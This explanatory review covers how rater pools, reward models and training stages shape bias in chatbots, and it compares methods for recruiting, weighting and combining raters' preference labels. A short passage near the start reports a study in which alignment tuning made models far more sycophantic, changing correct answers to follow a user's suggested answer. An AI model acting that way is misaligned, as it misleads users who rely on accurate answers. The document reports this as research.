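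Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tracked gender bias through the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They had each copy write stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the worker's gender. The table gives the odds that a story was about a woman, relative to the odds for the pretrained copy. The last column shows the share of stories that would be about women if the pretrained copy's share were half.

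| Latest stage of training | Odds of a woman | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.00 | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 73% |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 76% |

Later training made the model more likely to assume that a worker was a woman across occupations, but its stereotypes about which jobs women and men do persisted. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. That change is also the hardest to interpret, because the pretrained version couldn't follow instructions reliably and the researchers had to word its prompt differently.

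The cause of the shift is unclear. In the fine-tuning examples, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men, so the shift could not have been predicted from these counts.

When the prompt stated the worker's sex, training also affected stories about men and women differently. The content of stories about men was more varied after every later stage than in the pretrained version, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning and no longer clear after the next two stages. A disparity can therefore grow after pretraining, even while the model writes about women more often.

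Some biases barely show in pretrained models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how cues, such as an answer suggested by the user, affect a model's responses to questions it can answer correctly. In one comparison of training stages, such cues changed the response 5.3% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% afterwards. But the researchers found faint traces of the bias inside the pretrained models, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing tendency.

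The starting model and the fine-tuning examples clearly shape a model's general leanings, but none of these studies varied who the raters were, so they don't show how large the effect of rater composition is by comparison. Preference labels may still change a bias that began in pretraining. Shared labels brought the Llama and Gemma reward models closer together, and in the experiments with planted biases, preference training moved models far from where they had started.

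### Why one test of gender bias is not enough

Whether a reward model appears biased can depend on the test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) applied two gender tests to 16 dedicated reward models. In the first, WinoGender, the model scores pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they refer to a woman or a man. Six models tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six had no clear lean.

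In the second test, StereoSet, the model scores two continuations of a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. On the gender items, 12 of the same 16 models clearly tended to score the stereotypical continuation higher, and none clearly tended to score it lower.

To see how the results can differ, suppose three reward models choose between "he" and "she" in sentences about an engineer and a nurse.

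| Reward model | Engineer | Nurse | Male version chosen | Stereotype chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours men | he | he | 100% | 50% |
| Follows stereotypes | he | she | 50% | 100% |
| Reverses stereotypes | she | he | 50% | 0% |

A test that counts only how often the model picks the male version would show no lean in the second and third models, although they make opposite choices every time. The first model would pass a test that counts only stereotyped choices.

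ArmoRM-8B, a widely used reward model, shows a similar contrast. It scored the female version higher in about 51% of the WinoGender pairs, nearly an even split. But it chose the stereotype in about 67% of the StereoSet gender items, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely.

Averages over several kinds of stereotype can also mislead. Another of the five, Skywork-8B, chose the stereotype in 51% of all StereoSet items, but in 64% of those about gender and 43% of those about race. The wording of the prompt also matters. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, the share of WinoGender pairs in which Skywork-8B favoured the male version fell from about 73% to 61%.

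A researcher who changes the raters and uses only one of these tests could therefore miss an improvement or a harm. Both tests measure a reward model's scores, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not check how chatbots trained with those scores would behave.

They suggest that a reward model's lean towards women or men depends mostly on the particular training run, because models with partly overlapping preference data leaned in different directions. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size, starting model and training method. For race and religion, the family of the starting model was a better predictor of how well a reward model avoided stereotypes than the reward model's rank on a standard benchmark. That fits Christian and colleagues' findings, although models from the same family may also have learned from similar preference data.

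### Working conditions and instructions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same rater may give different labels under different working conditions. They hypothesise that raters under sustained psychological strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters work under such conditions, the model could learn this preference.

In one of their illustrations, raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain answer. The whole pool's preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. With a penalty weight of 0.1, perfect preference training would turn that 53% into about 77%.

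A larger pool or a different sex ratio would not remove this shift if the conditions stayed the same and affected women and men alike. Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

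A researcher could also mistake an effect of working conditions for an effect of who the raters are. Suppose most of a contractor's female raters work in an office that handles distressing conversations, and most of its male raters work elsewhere. A comparison of women's and men's labels would then confuse the effect of sex with the effect of the work, just as a comparison of court districts can confuse the effect of judges with that of prosecutors.

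The framework is a proposal for audits and contains no data from raters. Its figures are illustrative, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people choosing between chatbot answers. As a first step, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to check whether they can measure the comforting style reliably. To learn whether strain causes the style, researchers would need records of raters' work or an experiment that varies raters' working conditions.

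The evidence that instructions matter is better. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters to predict other people's reactions, the differences between groups nearly disappeared.

### Labels and principles from AI systems

Developers also use language models as raters. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated answers used in DPO for Tulu 3. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets often contain machine-written answers scored by an existing reward model.

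In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' labels match those of some groups of people better than others. They had three models produce 75,223 labels for the toxicity, offensiveness or politeness of texts that people had already labelled. They then calculated how often the models' labels matched those of annotators of different sexes, races and levels of education.

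The models' estimated chance of agreeing with an annotator was between 46% and 55% for every group, and no group had consistently higher agreement. The models agreed more with White annotators than with others on offensiveness and politeness, but less on one of the two toxicity datasets. On that same dataset they agreed less with men than with other annotators, but on the other toxicity dataset they agreed more with men. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than an annotator's background did.

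Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use language models to label data. Their results support this for average agreement on these tasks, but an average could hide large differences on texts about a particular group. They also studied how models that are now old rated single texts, so the results may not apply to choices between a chatbot's answers.

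Using one model as the only rater also means that its leanings affect every label, whereas many personal leanings cancel out in a large human pool. Adding a few more models may not solve this, because the three models in Brown and colleagues' study tended to agree more with the same groups within each dataset.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much today's leading chatbots still depend on human preference labels. Anthropic still uses some, alongside its written constitution. But Google DeepMind's results suggest that the training stages after supervised fine-tuning changed Gemini's safety behaviour little, regardless of who supplied the preferences.

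If a language model ranks answers according to written principles, the people who write the principles may matter more than any raters. Diversity could still have an effect if members of the public help write the principles, as they did for the ones Sana and colleagues used.

### A comparison with sentencing guidelines

Sentencing guidelines are the closest legal counterpart to written principles and detailed rater instructions. They leave judges less room to follow their own leanings, but Cohen and Yang found that even while the guidelines were binding, the racial gap in sentences differed somewhat with the party of the president who appointed the judge. Strict instructions may likewise reduce the effect of who the raters are without eliminating it.

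Guidelines can also contain a bias that replacing judges would not correct. Raeder argued that the federal sentencing guidelines were biased against women in this way. A rating manual or a constitution written with one kind of user in mind could have a similar effect, even if the raters who applied it were representative.

The influence of pretraining is less deliberate and less visible than that of guidelines. A commission writes and publishes guidelines, and a judge who departs from them can explain why. Probably nobody decided that Llama should favour "Freedom" over "Love", and a rater comparing two answers has no way of knowing about that bias.

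Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning shape a model before raters judge its answers, much as prosecutors' decisions shape a case before the judge passes sentence. A judge can only partly undo the effects of charging and plea bargaining, and raters are similarly limited to choosing between the answers they receive.

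## How should a rater pool be chosen and its labels combined?

A developer has to decide which raters to recruit and what to do when they disagree, even if raters are only one influence on a chatbot. These decisions are hard to separate because the same raters can produce opposite training labels depending on how the developer combines their choices.

### Whom to recruit

The usual advice comes from opinion polling. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, recommends that developers define the population they want to represent, set quotas for its subgroups, and recruit through several channels to reach people a single website would miss.

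A rater pool that mirrors the population does little to help a small group under majority rule. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a religious minority, and raters compare two answers about one of its festivals. Suppose also that 90% of the minority and 30% of everyone else prefer answer B.

| Recruiting rule | Minority's share of the pool | Share preferring B | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
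| Mirror the population | 10% | 36% | A |
| Equal numbers from each group | 50% | 60% | B |
| Only the people concerned | 100% | 90% | B |

In the first pool, the minority has its proportionate share of the votes but is outvoted. Even if all its members agreed, they could change the result only where the other raters were split more evenly than about 56 to 44. Even if the developer kept every label, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give answer B only about 0.3% of the time after perfect preference training with a penalty weight of 0.1.

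Equal numbers give the minority a real chance of winning, but each of its members then counts nine times as much as anyone else relative to the population. That is hard to defend on questions that affect everyone equally. Giving extra weight only to the people each question concerns avoids this problem, but someone has to decide who those people are. If the festival closes streets, for example, they include the neighbours.

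Recruiting and weighting don't have to follow the same rule. A mirrored pool of 200 has only 20 members of the minority. If they are evenly divided on a question, an estimate of the minority's opinion could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Pollsters often recruit extra members of small groups and then give each of their answers less weight in the total, and a developer could do the same. For sex, the choice between mirroring and equal numbers hardly matters, because women are about half of the population.

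Meta's researchers recruited raters in five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, for a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also shows that varied raters are not enough. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four answers to everyday prompts. People in every country differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and answers that stressed security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

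When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, so a religious rater choosing the best reply to someone in mourning would seldom have a religious one to choose. When the researchers told the models to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. One model with this instruction produced more useful training data than 21 models without it. A developer may therefore gain more from varying the answers than from varying the raters, as with the preference data that Bhatia and colleagues studied.

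### Correcting the balance afterwards

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted a correction from polling that requires no new raters. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, and it repeats labels from groups that the pool under-represents:

1. The developer identifies traits that affect how people label and records them for each rater.
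2. For each group, the developer divides its share of the population by its share of the pool.
3. The developer multiplies these weights by a constant and rounds them to whole numbers.
4. Each label then appears that many times in the training data.

In the paper's example, half the population is quick to take offence, but only a third of the pool is. Labels from these raters get a weight of 1.5, and labels from the others get 0.75. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 2 and 1, so each label from the quick-to-offend raters appears twice. A tweet with three labels from them and six from the others ends up with six from each group.

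Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with two types of simulated raters. For each tweet, they started with the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. They made one type of rater 5 to 30 percentage points more likely than that to call the tweet offensive, and the other type less likely by the same amount. Models trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and their errors grew as the difference between the two types increased. The correction reduced the errors to about the level of a balanced pool.

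The models' yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate with or without the correction, so it matters mainly to developers who use the predicted shares. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR had no clear benefit across all tweets, though it seemed to help on tweets the annotators disagreed about.

The simulation was an easier test of the method because it weighted raters by the trait that determined the labels. Weighting by a trait that doesn't affect the labels changes nothing, and in most rating tasks sex seems to have almost no effect on them. When Sana and colleagues weighted real raters, for example, their model hardly improved.

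Repeating labels also adds no information about the people who gave them. Suppose one rater in a pool of 40 is Black, in a country where 13% of people are Black. Repeating that rater's labels to match the population share exactly would make them 13% of the training signal, including any misreadings and personal quirks.

### Training for the worst-off group

Recruiting and reweighting both usually end with one reward model for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that one reward model can't serve groups with different preferences. It learns the pooled preference, which differs from a group's own preference by:

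(1 − the group's share of the labels) × the difference between the group and everyone else

If a group supplies 10% of the labels and picks an answer 20% of the time, while everyone else picks it 70% of the time, the reward model learns a preference of 65%, which is 45 points above the group's own rate. If the group supplied half of the labels, the gap would be 25 points. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a chatbot trained this way falls short of a group's ideal by at least a minimum amount, which is larger for smaller or more distinctive groups.

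They call this an impossibility result, but no single chatbot can be ideal for groups that want opposite things. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, also produces a single chatbot and changes only how far it falls short for each group. The method first groups raters by their choices, without using demographic data. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Then, at each stage of training the chatbot, it finds the group whose own reward model gives the chatbot the lowest score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score.

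The invented scores below, out of 10, show what this rule can do.

| Answer | Score from 90% of people | Score from the other 10% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 8.6 | 5 |
| D | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Between A and B, averaging selects A, while the worst-off rule selects B, which spares the minority a very poor answer and is only slightly worse for others. Between C and D, the worst-off rule selects D, so nine people in ten lose 3.5 points for the tenth to gain half a point. Because the method groups raters by taste, raters who share a prejudice could also become a group whose wishes the chatbot must satisfy.

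The larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with assigned tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

In three datasets, chatbots trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 56% to 60% of comparisons judged by the second group's tastes. Chatbots trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one pool won 45% or 46%. However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from an evenly split pool. When the single reward model was also trained on an even split, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was only 2 or 3 points higher in two datasets and 8 points higher in the third. With 50 test prompts, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

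### Different answers for different groups

A developer could also let the chatbot answer people differently depending on which groups they belong to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this with groups that the developer names in advance, such as women, parents or people who work from home, and that may overlap.

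They measure success by "distortion", which is the satisfaction a group would get from the fixed mix of answers that is best for it, divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80% of what that mix would give it. Keeping distortion low for every group is more demanding than protecting the worst-off group, because a group that isn't the worst off can still get far less than it could have.

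The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes for all the groups the user belongs to. The user then needs to make only one choice between two answers, which the method uses to adjust each of those mixes.

With enough users, and if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, each group's distortion is at most about:

(k / 2) × (e^k + 1) / (e^k − 1)

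Here k measures how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. The limit is 1.08 when k is 1 and 2.07 when k is 4. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. Someone who almost always picks the more satisfying answer will do so whether it is much better or only slightly better.

In one experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, but simulated each person's choice between two of the coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that learned one mix for everybody. The single learned mix was therefore worse for the worst-served group than serving all four coffees equally often without learning any preferences, which gave 1.12.

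In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated people of different ages and backgrounds rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. The corresponding distortions were 1.07 and 1.36.

The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to whenever the chatbot answers. That is harmless when the user asks about coffee, but a chatbot that recommends different salaries to women and men with identical CVs is biased, even if both groups are satisfied with the advice. The method also takes only users' satisfaction into account, so when a manager asks about a suitable punishment for an employee, the employee's views don't count.

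### Whom to ask on a limited budget

A developer can save money by having a language model predict most of people's choices and asking people only about the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask which people. For each person and question, the method estimates the model's likely error by comparing its prediction with those of three other models. It can give extra weight to people whose choices the model predicts badly and to a group that the developer wants to prioritise. It then selects the question with the largest weighted gain, updates its estimate for that person, and repeats until the budget runs out.

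The main experiments used invented characters with computer-generated preferences. The researchers trained some models only on predicted labels and others only on true labels. With true labels for a fifth of the comparisons, their method closed 75% to 86% of the average accuracy gap between these two groups of models. An existing method for choosing questions closed 50% to 59%.

Giving double weight to a random tenth of the characters raised the accuracy score of that group's labels by 9 to 10 points out of 100. But it used more than a third of the budget and made labels less accurate, both on average and for the tenth of characters whom the data represented worst. Adding extra weight for badly predicted characters recovered part of the lost accuracy.

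In the two collections where Ding and colleagues checked, changing these priorities altered the trained models' accuracy by at most 0.13 points, whether they measured it for everyone, for the favoured group or for the worst-served tenth. Replacing randomly chosen questions with the method's own choices made a difference of at least 0.37 points. At least with these characters, asking informative questions mattered more than favouring particular people.

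The researchers also had 13 people rank replies by how well they suited a character. Replies from models trained with the new method had an average rank of 2.30 (1 is best), compared with 2.75 for random questions and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. The raters were judging what would suit somebody else, so the rankings are only indirect evidence about real users.

A more basic weakness is that the method can't detect a mistake that all its models share. Suppose every model gives a person a 90% chance of picking answer A, when the true chance is 10%. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the method would estimate an error of 0.09, but the real error would average 0.73. The method would probably select someone else, so people whose answers language models consistently mispredict could be left out.

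### Predicting each group's judgement

If a model can predict how each group would label a text, the developer can decide later whose view should count. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents such a model for toxic posts. It combines a representation of the post with one component for the annotator's racial group and another for the group the post is about. With four racial groups, this takes eight components instead of one for each of the 16 pairings, some of which have very little data.

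The developer can then put all the weight on the targeted group's predicted judgement, weight the groups equally, or follow a company policy. Gupta and colleagues tested only the first option. Their model scored 0.65 on a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed toxic posts and false alarms, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in the share of toxic posts caught was 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for the other model. Their model still missed 47% of the toxic posts in the worst-served group. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.59 when software had to identify whom a post was about.

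These results measure how well the model predicts a group's judgement, not whether that judgement should prevail. The researchers warn that someone could choose weights that favour an already privileged group. They also left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because the data were too sparse, so some of the smallest groups had no influence.

Equal weighting did best overall in Wu, Chen and colleagues' *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), but the people were again simulated. A language model wrote opinions for different demographic groups in each country, and the researchers combined the resulting predictions to estimate how the country had answered survey questions. On the full set of questions, weighting all groups equally reduced the error by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the language model, compared with weighting by population.

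Weighting by population would have given a perfect answer if the predictions for every group and the population weights had all been correct, because the aim was to predict the opinion of the whole population. But the predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so weighting by size gave the worse predictions more influence. The population weights were also rough, since the method multiplied national figures for traits such as age and religion as if the traits were unrelated. Wu and colleagues therefore found a way to limit the damage from faulty predictions, but their result is not a reason to recruit equal numbers of real raters from each group.

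A model can also predict the whole population's choices accurately while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one of which picks an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Checking each group separately would expose the error, but dividing the population into smaller groups makes the estimates less certain.

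### A right to be heard or a more accurate label?

These methods can't tell a developer why raters' opinions should count. Coyne shows that the answer affects nearly every other choice.

If labels are evidence about a fact, the developer should look for raters who are likely to be right and may exclude the others. Majority voting is then well justified. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and making the pool more representative won't help unless the new raters know more.

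If raters have a right to be heard, their choices count because of who they are, as voters' choices do. Coyne finds it implausible that a single rater has such authority. A random or representative group could have it, provided that the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions and doesn't overrule them whenever it dislikes the result. Disagreement within such a group isn't a sign of error, so the developer has no reason to drop raters for disagreeing with the majority.

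A representative group can choose a false answer, or one that treats a minority unfairly. Relying on experts instead gives power to whoever decides who counts as an expert. Experts can also label many items differently from ordinary raters, as the company experts did when rating chatbot safety.

Two reasons could justify giving extra weight to raters from a targeted group. They may understand better what a phrase means, or they may deserve a larger say because they suffer the harm. Researchers can test the first reason, and if outsiders with some training understood the phrases equally well, only the second would still justify the extra weight. Boyd and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they asked whether female judges contributed information or acted as representatives of women.

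On either view, a few people can't represent their whole group. If 60% of a group objects to an answer, a panel of three randomly chosen members would approve it by majority vote 35% of the time, and a panel of 15 would approve it 21% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a demographic group has one standard viewpoint, a form of the ecological fallacy.

Instructions to raters could make this problem worse. Coyne suggests that a developer who wants raters to exercise authority might ask them to answer "as a representative of the community". Some raters may then report what they think their group is supposed to believe.

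Coyne recommends having each quality of an answer judged separately, by raters suited to judging it. For the manager's question about an employee who broke a rule, employment lawyers could check whether each answer states the law correctly, and a representative sample of the public could choose how lenient the advice should be. The company's own staff could judge whether the tone suits its product. The developer would still have to decide what to do when these judgements conflict, for example when the public prefers an answer that the lawyers consider wrong.
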